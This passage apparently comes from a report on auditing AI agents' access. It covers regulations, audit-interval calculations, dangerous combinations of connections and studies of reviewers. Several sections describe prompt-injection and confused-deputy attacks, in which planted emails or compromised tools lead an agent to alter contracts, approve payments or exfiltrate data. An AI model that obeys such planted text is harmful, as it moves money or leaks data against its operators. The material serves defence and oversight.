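*Control 1.2* only partly achieves this. One of its three signers, the technical owner, tests permissions that he or she manages and assembles the evidence. The compliance officer then reviews that evidence and may not notice what the owner left out. A better safeguard is the playbook's separate quarterly exercise, in which internal auditors examine the evidence as a regulator would.

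Independent review depends on goodwill more than any other mechanism here. The reviewer needs prompt, honest answers from the builders, and support from management when the builders disagree with the review. Outside reviewers also know less about the work, so they are more likely to cut off something useful or accept a technical explanation they can't assess. One workable arrangement lets the reviewer suspend a connection without anyone else's approval and requires the owner to justify it with evidence before anyone restores it.

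### A gateway that checks the register

A gateway between agents and the systems they use refuses any connection missing from the register. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies, recommends most parts of this arrangement. It says organisations should keep a trusted registry, deny access to any agent or cryptographic key not in it, and have a central service authorise each request as the agent runs.

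Teams will register their agents if a gateway stops unregistered ones from working. Otherwise, registration is a chore with no benefit to the team that does it, so people skip it.

Microsoft says that Entra allows every token request from agents by default if a company has no access policy for them. An administrator has to write a rule to block unapproved agents. Microsoft suggests labeling each agent with its approval status, such as "In_Review" or "Finance_Approved", and basing access on the label.

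Such a policy can easily leave gaps. Some agents have both an agent identity and a paired user account, for systems that accept only users, and a policy for one does not cover the other. Entra also keeps issuing tokens to an agent it rates as high risk unless a policy blocks agents with that rating. Entra can't evaluate calls that never reach it, such as those an agent makes to an outside service with a static key.

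A gateway also tolerates errors in the register less than any other mechanism, because a clerical omission stops work at once. If the gateway fails, it can stop every agent in the company. Many teams would be wise to run it first in a mode that logs the connections it would refuse but still allows them, then fix the register and turn on enforcement.

A gateway also does not evaluate the reasons given for a connection, so it will accept a vague purpose as readily as a precise one. An attacker who takes control of a registered agent can still use the connections that the register allows.

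### Platforms that ask for reasons

Some software platforms already require a written reason for each permission. If an outside app requests a scope that Google classes as sensitive, such as access to a user's calendar, its developer must explain why the app needs it and why a narrower scope wouldn't be enough. Google warns users and limits how many can connect until it approves the app. The Chrome Web Store asks developers of browser extensions to justify each permission and describe the extension's single purpose. It can reject or remove an extension that requests excessive permissions.

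Platforms can enforce these reviews because they control developers' access to users. But the reviews are a weak substitute for a justification audit. A platform assesses what an app is designed to do for everyone, and doesn't know whether a particular company still needs it. A calendar app can have a good reason to read calendars and still be connected to the account of a team that stopped using it in March. Google also exempts apps that an organisation builds for its own staff, which would include many companies' own agents.

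### Laws, standards and outside auditors

The rules on access apply to different organisations. NIST's catalogue applies to US federal agencies, and many contractors adopt it. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies by contract to companies that handle card data. New York's Part 500 covers state-licensed banks, insurers and other financial companies, and JD Supra reports that the regulator gave them until 1 May 2025 to have least privilege and periodic reviews in place. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, applies to financial firms, and its 2024 technical standards set out the details.

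SOC 2 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) also spread the practice of access reviews, though neither prescribes them. For a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a service company's controls, usually at customers' request. SOX requires companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting. C1's *NYDFS 23 NYCRR 500 and least privilege access*, a vendor's guide, notes that companies subject to SOC 2 or SOX usually have long experience of access reviews.

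| Rule | What it requires | Accounts that belong to software | Interval | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | Review accounts against the organisation's account rules | Covered: service accounts are a listed type | The organisation decides | None of its own; depends on the law or contract that applies it |
| NIST AC-6(7) | Review privileges "to validate the need" for them, then reassign or remove | Covered if the organisation includes them | The organisation decides | As for AC-2 |
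| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Confirm that access "remains appropriate for the function being performed" | Covered: written for application and system accounts | Set by the company's own risk analysis | Failed assessment and contractual penalties |
| New York 23 NYCRR 500.7 | Review user access and remove what is "no longer necessary" | Limits cover privileged service accounts; the review duty refers to "user" access | At least yearly | Enforcement by the state regulator, including fines |
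| DORA technical standards | Update access rights where changes are necessary | Not singled out; the interval depends on the system | Yearly, or every six months for critical or important functions | Penalties from national supervisors |
| Essential Eight | End privileged access unless somebody revalidates it | Not singled out | 12 months, or 45 days without activity | A lower maturity rating |
| SOC 2 | Show that the company's own access controls worked | Covered if within the audit's scope | The company decides | A critical report that customers can read |
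| SOX | Assess controls over financial reporting | Covered if they could affect the accounts | None for access reviews | A reported weakness; liability for executives in serious cases |

NIST's AC-6(7) comes closest to a justification audit. According to its explanatory note, a periodic review should determine whether the rationale for a privilege "remains valid", and the organisation should take corrective action if it can't revalidate the need. The organisation therefore has to justify keeping access. But it chooses how often to review and which classes of user to cover, so an agency could comply by reviewing its human administrators once a year without ever reviewing an agent.

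The neighbouring control, AC-2, provides some enforcement. One of its enhancements requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired, break policy, have been inactive for a set period or no longer belong to any user. An agent's account could fall into the last category when its owner leaves, if the organisation treats the owner as the user. The text was written for accounts used by people and doesn't define whether an agent's owner counts as its user.

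PCI DSS is clearer about software. According to WithPCI's *All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, which reproduces the standard's text, the company must address inappropriate access and have management acknowledge that the rest is appropriate. The matching rule for people's accounts requires a review at least every six months, according to myctrl.tools, an online catalogue of controls. For software accounts, the company sets its own interval. That is defensible for a payroll program that does the same thing for ten years, but it fits AI agents badly because their tasks can change faster than employees' jobs do.

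The wording of New York's rule fits AI agents poorly. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Access privileges and management* limits access to what is necessary for "the user's job", and its yearly review covers "user access privileges". The regulation's definition of an authorised user includes the word "agent", but there it means a person who acts for the company. The regulation covers software through its definition of a privileged account, which includes service accounts that can do things ordinary users can't, such as adding accounts or changing a system's configuration.

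The payments agent reads mail and drafts payments, so it may well be neither a person nor a privileged account. A regulator could still argue that the duty to remove accounts and access that are "no longer necessary" covers it, and a cautious company would assume it does. This broader reading already appears in compliance catalogues. For example, *IAC-17—Periodic Review of Account Privileges* from myctrl.tools links the New York rule to a general control that expressly includes service accounts, but a catalogue's mapping has no legal force.

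Of the rules in the table, only the Essential Eight's removes access without waiting for a reviewer. *ACSC Essential Eight*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Drata, lists automatic disabling of access after 45 days of inactivity and yearly re-approval at the second maturity level, so a company that aims only for the first level can leave both out.

SOC 2 and SOX audits are enforced through reputational and financial pressure. An auditor who asks for evidence of access reviews and finds none can say so in a report that customers or investors will see. Excess access can be a finding even without an attack. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes reviews at a consumer finance project that found agents with service-account access that no job role justified. This kind of audit could cover AI agents well before any regulator writes a rule for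 them, because the auditor only has to ask who approved the account.

### Where the quarterly interval comes from

None of the rules in the table sets a quarterly interval. The strongest source for one is the Center for Internet Security's voluntary quarterly check that every active account is authorised. That check covers accounts rather than connections, so an agent could pass it with eight connections that nobody has reviewed since launch.

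Much of the rest is advice that goes further than the rule it explains. WithPCI recommends quarterly reviews of user accounts, although the standard allows six months between them. C1 recommends quarterly reviews for New York companies, which are only required to review access once a year. Both suggestions are reasonable, but readers of a compliance guide could easily mistake them for law.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, may be one legal source of the audit requirement, but unofficial guides disagree on whether it sets a review interval. The Art of Service's *AC-6(7): Review of User Privileges* lists FedRAMP's interval for AC-6(7) as at least quarterly, while myctrl.tools' *AC-6 (07) Least Privilege* reports that FedRAMP sets no interval of its own. A company that sells to the US government should check FedRAMP's own baseline before relying on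 either guide.

Financial reporting probably helped make quarterly access reviews a habit. Companies listed in the US report every quarter, and SOX requires their chief executives and finance chiefs to certify those reports. It is convenient to use the same schedule for checking who can alter the accounts, and a company that has a process for quarterly reviews tends to use it for everything else. This explanation is an inference from how the rules fit together, and SOX doesn't mention access reviews.

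Even financial systems aren't always reviewed quarterly. The North Carolina Office of the State Controller has the finance chief of each state body review all users of the Office's systems once a year, and privileged accounts twice a year. Reviewers check, among other things, whether every listed user is still an active employee, which wouldn't help them assess an AI agent.

The clearest quarterly schedule for AI agents is in *Control 1.2*, which is voluntary and sets that schedule mainly for lower-risk agents. According to the playbook, its intervals and thresholds are calibrated to a particular organisation's baseline, and others should recalculate them before adopting them. Quarterly audits are therefore a sensible custom, but a company would have trouble naming a rule that requires them.

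### What governments advise for agents

The most specific official advice on agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which New Zealand's NCSC and agencies from Australia, Canada, the UK and the US published on 1 May 2026. The five countries share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". Three of their recommendations amount to parts of a justification audit:

- Reconcile the registry of agents "periodically" with the agents that are actually running.
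- Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them "regularly" for drift, impersonation or misconfiguration.
- Arrange regular reviews by third parties of systems in which agents hold privileged access.

The guidance sets no interval for any of these. It is advisory, and its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. No agency will penalise a company for ignoring it, although a court or an insurer might later ask why the company did.

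Its clearest argument for repeated review is a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity made every change. A later audit might have narrowed the access before the attack, but granting less access at the start would have had the same result.

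The agencies also want controls that a periodic audit cannot provide. They advise organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges and to set a time limit on any authority one agent delegates to another. They prefer credentials that expire when a job is complete. These measures would shorten the list an auditor has to check.

The guidance advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but acknowledges that governance designed for people "does not always" carry over to agents. In practice, this means using the rules in the table. A business that handles card data could treat its agent as an application account under PCI DSS and set the review interval in its risk analysis. It could choose quarterly reviews, and the speed at which agents change would be a good reason to do so.

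### The EU AI Act and US bank supervision

The EU's AI Act is the main law that addresses AI systems directly, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets credit or a job. A company that uses one (a "deployer" in the Act) must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

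These duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The Act also affects how providers build high-risk systems, which could help an auditor. Guda and colleagues cite Article 12, which requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee and stop them. Oversight must increase with the system's autonomy. They conclude that an agent no human can halt fails Article 14 even if nobody ever attacks it.

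None of this creates a duty to re-justify access. The logs required by the Act could show that a credit agent read a customer's medical file, and its overseers would have the power to stop the agent. But no article requires them to review every few months why the agent has access to medical files. An agent that drafts payments to suppliers probably isn't high-risk, so any duty to justify its access would have to come from other laws. If the invoices contain personal data, the GDPR's purpose limitation rule already applies.

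US banking supervisors, by contrast, have so far left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk, where banks would expect to find rules on them. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. According to Guda and colleagues, it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these "are novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to cover them with their general risk management.

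*Control 1.2* nevertheless lists SR 26-2 among the rules it helps firms satisfy, and calls for a model risk manager to review higher-risk agents against it. A bank can apply the guidance more widely than it must, which seems wise for an agent that moves money, but it shouldn't tell its staff that SR 26-2 requires the review. Rules on accounts and access still apply to the bank, because an agent needs some kind of account whether or not anyone calls it a model.

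### Penalties

Regulators have punished organisations for access that nobody needed. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital, near Lisbon, €400,000 under the GDPR. The hospital employed 296 doctors, but its system had 985 active accounts with a doctor's access to patient records. Other staff could also see clinical files they didn't need for their work.

The fine shows that a regulator can treat excess access as an offence in itself. This case was easy to prove because the authority could compare the number of accounts with the number of doctors, without having to establish what any particular account was for. For a company's agents, there is no equivalent headcount to compare access against. To show that an agent has access it doesn't need, a regulator would first have to establish what the agent is supposed to do, and a company without justification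 records may be unable to say.

So far, no regulator appears to have penalised an organisation for an AI agent's unneeded or unreviewed access. A first case would most likely rest on an existing duty, such as the GDPR's data security rules or New York's access rules, because no law written for agents applies yet.

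## What theory says about how often to audit and what an audit can miss

No rule sets the interval between audits, so an organisation has to choose one. A short calculation helps by giving the average time a connection remains after the agent stops needing it.

### How long unneeded access survives

Suppose audits take place every T days, and an agent stops needing a connection at a random moment between two of them. On average, the next audit is T/2 days away. Let p be the probability that an audit catches the connection, and assume for now that p is the same each time, whatever earlier audits found. It then takes 1/p audits on average to catch the connection. The first comes after T/2 days and each later one adds T days:

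expected survival = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Any delay between the decision and the removal comes on top.

| Audit | Chance of catching an unneeded connection | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (90 days) | 100% | 45 days |
| Quarterly | 50% | 135 days |
| Quarterly | 20% | 405 days |
| Yearly | 100% | 182.5 days |
| Weekly scan | 50% | 10.5 days |

A quarterly audit that catches fewer than about 40% of unneeded connections therefore does worse than a perfect yearly one. Doubling an audit's catch rate also helps slightly more than doubling its frequency. If a quarterly audit catches 20% of unneeded connections, each one survives 405 days on average. Holding the audit twice as often reduces that to 202.5 days, while doubling the catch rate reduces it to 180.

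Some unneeded connections last much longer than the average. At a catch rate of 20%, about 41% of them survive four audits in a row, a full year. At 50%, about 6% do.

Slow removal can offset the benefit of frequent audits. If a company scans weekly, catches half of the unneeded connections each time and takes 30 days to remove them, an unneeded connection lasts 40.5 days on average. A quarterly audit that catches all of them, with same-day removal, is almost as good, at 45 days.

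Safety engineers use the same reasoning for faults that stay hidden until a test, such as a seized shutdown valve. Control Global's *SIS* gives the average probability that such a device fails when needed as half the fault rate times the test interval. The engineers' counterpart of p is "proof test coverage", the chance that a test reveals an existing fault. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* warns that a manufacturer's coverage figure may need checking against the actual test conditions. A company could check its own p by adding a few harmless, unneeded connections before an audit and counting how many the reviewers catch.

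### When audits repeat the same mistake

The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the connection. In practice, a reviewer who wrongly believed in July that an old database was still in use will probably believe it again in October, because the record, the log and the owner are the same.

Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* separates the faults a test can reveal from those it can't. The latter may stay hidden for the system's whole life unless somebody needs the faulty part or an overhaul renews everything.

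The difference can be large. Two companies might each catch half of their unneeded connections at the first audit. At one company, every audit has an independent 50% chance of catching each remaining unneeded connection, so these connections survive 135 days on average. The other company's method catches the obvious half and can never detect the rest. If the agents run for another three years, the undetectable connections last 1,095 days and the overall average is 570. At the second audit, the first company catches half of the connections it missed before, while the second company catches none, even though all of the ones it missed are still there. A fall in the number of findings is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no unneeded connections left.

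Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, say that assuming every test reveals all faults is overly optimistic for many applications. One reason is that tests that reveal more, such as deliberately upsetting an industrial process, are often impractical or even dangerous. Auditors have a similar problem, since few companies would switch off a fraud-detection agent's connection just to learn whether anyone needs it.

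Changing the reviewer or the questions makes the audits more independent. A company can also copy the engineers' overhaul by occasionally removing all of an agent's connections and restoring only those that somebody requests and justifies. This catches access that no reviewer thought to question, though it will also interrupt some useful work.

The half-interval wait also depends on access becoming unneeded at times unrelated to the audit calendar. If a company audits on 20 September and its projects finish on 30 September, their leftover connections wait about 80 days for the next audit instead of 45. *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019), a paper on machine maintenance, avoids the problem by calculating the wait from the distribution of failure times. In practice, a company can shorten the wait by holding the audit shortly after projects usually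 end.

### Fixed dates or surprise audits

An audit also gives owners a reason to keep access tidy, and economists have studied whether surprise inspections motivate people better. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator that can learn a firm's quality only through costly inspections. In their model, the regulator should inspect at fixed intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment, if it mainly wants to motivate the firm.

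*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models a worker on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Inspections work best on fixed dates if the worker's effort mainly brings the breakthrough closer, and at random times if it mainly delays a breakdown. Keeping an agent's access narrow mainly delays a breakdown, which favours auditing at random times.

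*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds instead that fixed inspections achieve maximum compliance in a setting where compliance lapses at random times and the inspected party is expected to report its own lapses. The inspector suspends inspections while the party admits to a lapse.

All three models concern a person or firm that can choose how hard to try, so they apply to an agent's owner and not to the agent. Much unneeded access probably remains because owners forget to remove it, and surprise audits do little to prevent that. Fixed dates therefore seem right for the main audit. Random spot checks make sense for high-risk agents whose owners might tidy up access just before a known audit date.

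### Scheduled audits, continuous checks and task-scoped access

The best argument for scheduled audits is that only people know what a connection is for. When a manager cancels a project, the agent may keep making the same calls with no change in its logs. A scheduled audit prompts somebody to ask about the project anyway. It can also find problems that nobody foresaw, which an automatic detector would miss because it finds only what somebody built it to find.

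Critics reply that the reviewers often don't know the purpose either. Balboni (2026), in *Non-Human Identity Governance*, argues that reviewers without usage information have to guess, so they approve everything. Balboni works for Oasis Security, which has a commercial interest in the alternative, but the argument is plausible. However, it is mostly an argument that p is low, and better logs could raise p while the schedule stays in place.

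Advocates of continuous checks also object to auditing at intervals, because agents change between audits. NHI Management Group's *Why do AI agents make access review and recertification less effective?* points out that a quarterly review can confirm a permission even though the agent's task, tools or data have changed materially. An agent that is safe at 9 a.m. may be dangerous five minutes later if somebody alters its prompt or tools. A check triggered by the change happens almost immediately. Balboni would have software continuously flag unused access and excess privileges, and would base accountability on observed behaviour instead of sign-offs.

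But Balboni's own list of questions about a software identity includes its business justification, which can't be inferred from its behaviour. Continuous checks are also especially prone to repeating a mistake, because a daily scan that can't recognise an expired purpose will miss it every day.

A calculation illustrates AWS's case for combining scans with audits. Suppose that 60% of unneeded connections can be identified from logs and only a person can recognise the other 40%. A weekly scan with a 50% catch rate removes the first group in 10.5 days on average, and a quarterly audit with the same catch rate removes the second in 135 days. The average with both is about 60 days, compared with 135 for the audit alone. With the scan alone, 40% of the unneeded connections would stay indefinitely. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever there are some purposes that software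 cannot detect.

Advocates of task-scoped access prefer to have little to audit. If a credential expires after an hour, unneeded access lasts an hour at most, even if nobody notices it. Surapani and colleagues explain how an agent can obtain its first credential without already holding broad access. The agent keeps a permanent identity that proves only which software it is, and a separate service grants authority to act after evaluating the user, the policy and the requested call.

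Task-scoped access has practical problems too. A credential can outlast its task, or expire halfway through and force a new approval. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad permissions that also cover later requests.

The rules that issue task-scoped access also need to be audited. For example, a rule might give an agent permission to approve payments for one hour whenever it starts an invoice task. An agent that starts such a task every half hour would hold that permission all day, even though each credential lasts only an hour. If the company no longer needs the rule, the survival formula estimates that a quarterly audit with a 50% catch rate would leave it in place for 135 days on average.

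NHI Management Group therefore asks whether the policy, as well as the identity, has an approver, and advises recertifying the policy for each kind of task that a long-running agent performs. An auditor should check which tasks trigger a rule, what access it grants, who can edit it, and whether the access ends with the task. There should be far fewer rules than credentials, so the auditor can give each rule more attention. But a mistake in one rule affects every task it covers. The service that issues credentials also needs an audit, because anyone who controls it can create access at will.

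The disagreement is over how much human review is still worthwhile once the automatic controls work. That depends on how many connections have purposes that software can't detect, which each organisation would have to find out for itself. Task-scoped access should come first where tasks have clear ends, because it doesn't require anyone to notice a problem. People can then use the scheduled audit to review the rules and any remaining standing access.

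### Connections that are dangerous together

An agent with eight connections has 28 pairs of connections and 56 groups of three, and an audit that checks connections one at a time covers none of these combinations. The payments agent's mailbox and payment tool are one such pair. Each may be justified on its own, but together they give a stranger a way to influence the company's payments.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a small example to prove that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities, an agent with only one of them can't produce it, but an agent with both can. Two sets of capabilities can therefore each be safe while their union is unsafe. Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is old.

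In the model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, so removing a connection never creates a dangerous combination. But the model doesn't include safeguards, and in practice removing a connection to a fraud checker could do harm. A forbidden result may also require three or more capabilities, so checking pairs isn't enough.

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs the private data to have something to steal, the untrusted content to give the agent instructions, and the external communication to get the data out.

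Given a list of such rules, software can check an agent quickly. It starts with the agent's capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results to them and repeats until nothing new appears. If the results include a forbidden one, the combination is unsafe. Writing the rules is the difficult part, because the software can't warn about a combination that the rules don't cover.

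Simple rules also raise many false alarms. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data out. The scanner cleared 651 skills individually, but it flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs they form. Two language models gave a first opinion on a sample of 200 flags, and a human then checked them. After weighting the sample to match the full set, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flags were real risks. A reviewer would have to examine five or six flags to find one real problem.

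An agent also won't necessarily use a dangerous combination of skills. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, and changed only which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a flagged pair installed, fewer than the 17 of 18 with no skills installed.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) appears to contradict this. In its tests, one skill found a target and another could act on it. When the agent had both skills, attack success rose sharply, averaging 34% and 36% in two versions of the test and exceeding 90% for one model, DeepSeek-V4. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' user asked directly for the harmful act, so the skills had little to add, whereas in the 2026 paper's tests one skill supplied information that the other needed. An auditor should therefore pay particular attention to pairs of connections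 where one's output can become the other's input.

### The confused deputy

The mailbox and the payment tool are dangerous together because of the confused deputy problem. In the invoice case described earlier, a stranger sent the request to an agent that the company had authorized to make payments.

Surapani and colleagues identify three ways AI agents differ from the older programs that had this problem. A model's decision depends on its prompt and chance, so the same message may fail today and work tomorrow. Authority is spread across users, operators, sub-agents and services, so no single component has information about all of it. And the malicious request arrives as ordinary content, such as an email or a web page, which the agent has permission to read.

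Identity checks don't catch this, because the credential is genuine. Filters for malicious text help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 2% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. That risk is too high when the result is an irreversible payment.

The harm depends on what the agent can do when it reads the text. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose that an agent which has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it changes anything in the same session. Object capabilities are an older and stricter design. A program has no general authority and can act only on things it has received a reference to, so planted text cannot make it use unrelated authority. The review found no agent framework that enforces this design from end to end. An auditor can at least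 check whether one agent both reads strangers' text and takes irreversible actions, and what safeguards separate the two.

### Least autonomy

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is necessary but doesn't account for agents that can influence each other. Parisel proposes a static analysis, which examines the permissions as configured without running the agents.

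The analysis first places every resource in a tree of the organisation, with divisions near the top and teams below them. It then measures how far apart two actions are:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in finance and engineering are 0.219 apart, while two in the same finance team are 0.014 apart. A large value means the permissions reach across the organisation.

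The next step is to map which agents can influence others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The map includes only links whose reach meets a threshold set by the organisation. Each agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself plus everything that can be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through others.

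A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- Somebody has explicitly authorised every link on the map.
- No group of agents can combine approval powers or separated domains in a way the policy forbids.

In one of Parisel's examples, an agent that requests a release writes evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to grant the release. Both agents stay within their own limits and each permission looks reasonable, but the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request. An audit that checks each connection separately would approve them all.

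Parisel's procedure has seven steps. The organisation sets up the tree, labels, policies and thresholds in the first four, then repeats the last three whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. The procedure therefore suits audits triggered by changes better than quarterly audits.

No one has evaluated the theory in practice yet, and it depends on accurate labels and well-chosen thresholds. It also measures organisational distance instead of the severity of an action, so reading a file and deleting it count as equally distant from everything else. This is a serious weakness for the mailbox and the payment tool, which would be only about 0.014 apart if both belonged to the same finance team, far below the example's limit of 0.5. The labels also don't record whether outsiders can write to a resource. The analysis could therefore pass the most obvious dangerous pair in accounts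 payable and flag a harmless agent that reads reports from two divisions.

### Adding a test of combinations

A justification audit can test combinations without adopting the whole theory. The auditor answers four questions about each connection and adds the answers to its justification record:

- Can outsiders put text into it?
- Does it give access to private data?
- Can it send information outside the organisation?
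- Can it make changes that are hard to reverse?

Software then combines the answers for each agent with those for any agents that agent can direct or influence, and compares the result with a list of forbidden combinations. People review only the matches. Software has to do the first check because 40 agents with eight connections each have 1,120 pairs of connections, not counting pairs that span two agents.

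When a match is real, the company can remove a connection, require a person's approval between the two, or prevent the agent from using both in one session. It can also divide the work between two agents, but this helps only if the first can't pass a stranger's instructions to the second. For example, an agent that reads invoices could send only an amount, a supplier number and a date, in fixed formats that leave no room for other text. If the company keeps the combination, somebody should record its purpose and owner, as for a single connection.

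The answers to the four questions must describe what the tool really does. *ACaM* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose code contains dangerous behaviour that its description omits. An auditor who relied on that description would answer "no" to all four. *ACaM* analyses the agent's code to map what it can do, including capabilities that are not in any description.

### When justified access is misused

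An agent can also do harm with a single connection that passes every test. For example, an agent that needs to draft payments can draft the same one twice. Surapani and colleagues describe an email call that is technically valid but contains customer data from a different task. They also note that a call may be right as the first step of a task and wrong as the fiftieth. If the agent has a memory, text an outsider planted in one session can return in a later one and appear to be trusted information.

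A justification audit can't prevent such misuse, because that requires a check on each action. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each piece of data a record of where it may go. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both were allowed. A summary of a confidential document therefore can't leave the company, even if the agent has permission to read the document and to send messages. Across 82 tasks and five models, this reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and agents still completed at least 96% of harmless tasks. The method works only for data movements that the checking software can detect, and it relies on accurate declarations of what each tool does.

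An audit can still detect some misuse afterwards if the auditor compares a sample of logged calls with the recorded purpose. For the payments agent, the auditor would open a few drafts and check that each matches a real invoice. The auditor couldn't learn this from the usual count of how often the agent used the connection.

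## Experiments on reviewers and on agents with narrowed access

How long an unneeded connection stays in place depends heavily on p, the chance that an audit catches it. No published experiment appears to have measured p for audits of AI agents. The closest evidence is from two studies of people reviewing employees' access. Several newer experiments have tested agents, either by predicting how little access a task requires or by offering a choice between weak and powerful tools. Their results are relevant to how much access an audit can remove before work starts to fail.

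### How well people judge access

*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) began with interviews about how organisations review access. The interviews revealed problems with the number of items to review, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases, such as an employee covering for a colleague on leave. Jaferian's thesis behind this work, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, describes a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49.

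The interviews also suggest another reason for quarterly reviews. Managers don't regard reviews as their real job, so many skip them. According to a later summary of the findings, some organisations that only have to review access once a year do it every quarter, hoping that a poor turnout won't make them fail.

Jaferian and his co-authors concluded that a reviewer needs to know who the user is, what the job involves, what access the user has and how that access has changed. They designed a review screen called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants (the thesis gives 430). With AuthzMap, people worked faster on five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate on only one task and less accurate on another.

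A better screen therefore mostly saves time, and there is little reason to expect it to improve decisions. It is still worth showing the justification record, the log and the last decision side by side, because an auditor who finishes sooner can question more owners.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) measured the mistakes more closely. They recruited 102 participants at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security. Each played the manager of a fictional marketing department, received a short document on what its three teams do, and decided whether to keep or remove each of 160 grants of access, half of which were excessive.

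The average participant took 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision. The share of grants that were excessive fell from 50% before the review to 21.6% after it. The paper's averages imply that a typical participant caught about 61 of the 80 excessive grants (76%) and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 legitimate ones (12%). The paper's figure for missing access is only 2.9%, but its denominator includes 232 permissions that the fictional employees never had.

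If a quarterly audit of agents caught 76% of unneeded connections, an unneeded connection would last about 73 days on average, which would be a good result. But half of the grants in the experiment were wrong, and real registers probably have a smaller share of wrong grants. Ten specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated that about 23% of grants in mid-sized and large organisations are excessive. With that share and the same error rates, roughly a third of removals would be mistakes. This supports suspending doubtful connections before deleting them.

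The experiment mainly tested preselected answers. A third of the participants saw every grant already marked "accept", a third saw every grant marked "reject", and the rest had no preselection. The two groups with preselected answers took an average of 19 and 21 minutes, compared with 26 for the group without. Preselecting "reject" raised the number of removals from about 68 to 77 per person, but the quality of the decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. A company therefore shouldn't expect preselected answers to make owners more careful.

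Baumer and colleagues also used the data to estimate how right or wrong advice affects reviewers, which matters for tools like Microsoft's abandoned Access Review Agent. They regrouped the decisions into one set where every preselection was right and another where every one was wrong. The same arithmetic as before gives about 64 catches and seven wrong removals with right advice, and about 59 catches and 13 wrong removals with wrong advice. Part of this gap comes from two participants who accepted or rejected everything.

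So the participants overrode a lot of the advice, both good and bad, which is reassuring only if the software is poor. However, a ticked box is weak advice. A language model that writes a plausible paragraph for each recommendation might sway reviewers much more, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

Two findings could help an organisation spot careless reviews. The six participants who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than the rest, although across all participants the time taken had no significant relation to quality. Participants' ratings of their own performance also had a correlation of about 0.6 with their accuracy, so an auditor could ask owners how sure they are and recheck the doubtful answers. Unlike the students in the study, though, an owner who has just signed a statement for the compliance officer has something to lose by admitting doubt.

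Requiring a written reason may not help. One of the specialists recalled that when a system made reviewers enter a note for each grant, one reviewer typed question marks every time to get past the check. Reviewers could do the same with a purpose field in a justification record.

Real reviewers remove far less access than the students did. Baumer and colleagues cite an organisation whose reviewers revoked 1.2% of the access they examined. If the specialists' estimate of 23% applied there, those reviewers caught at most about 5% of the excess. Baumer and colleagues suggest some likely reasons. Revoking access goes against the interests of a real colleague. People also notice a wrong removal quickly and blame the reviewer, while a wrong approval stays hidden and everyone who previously approved the access shares the blame.

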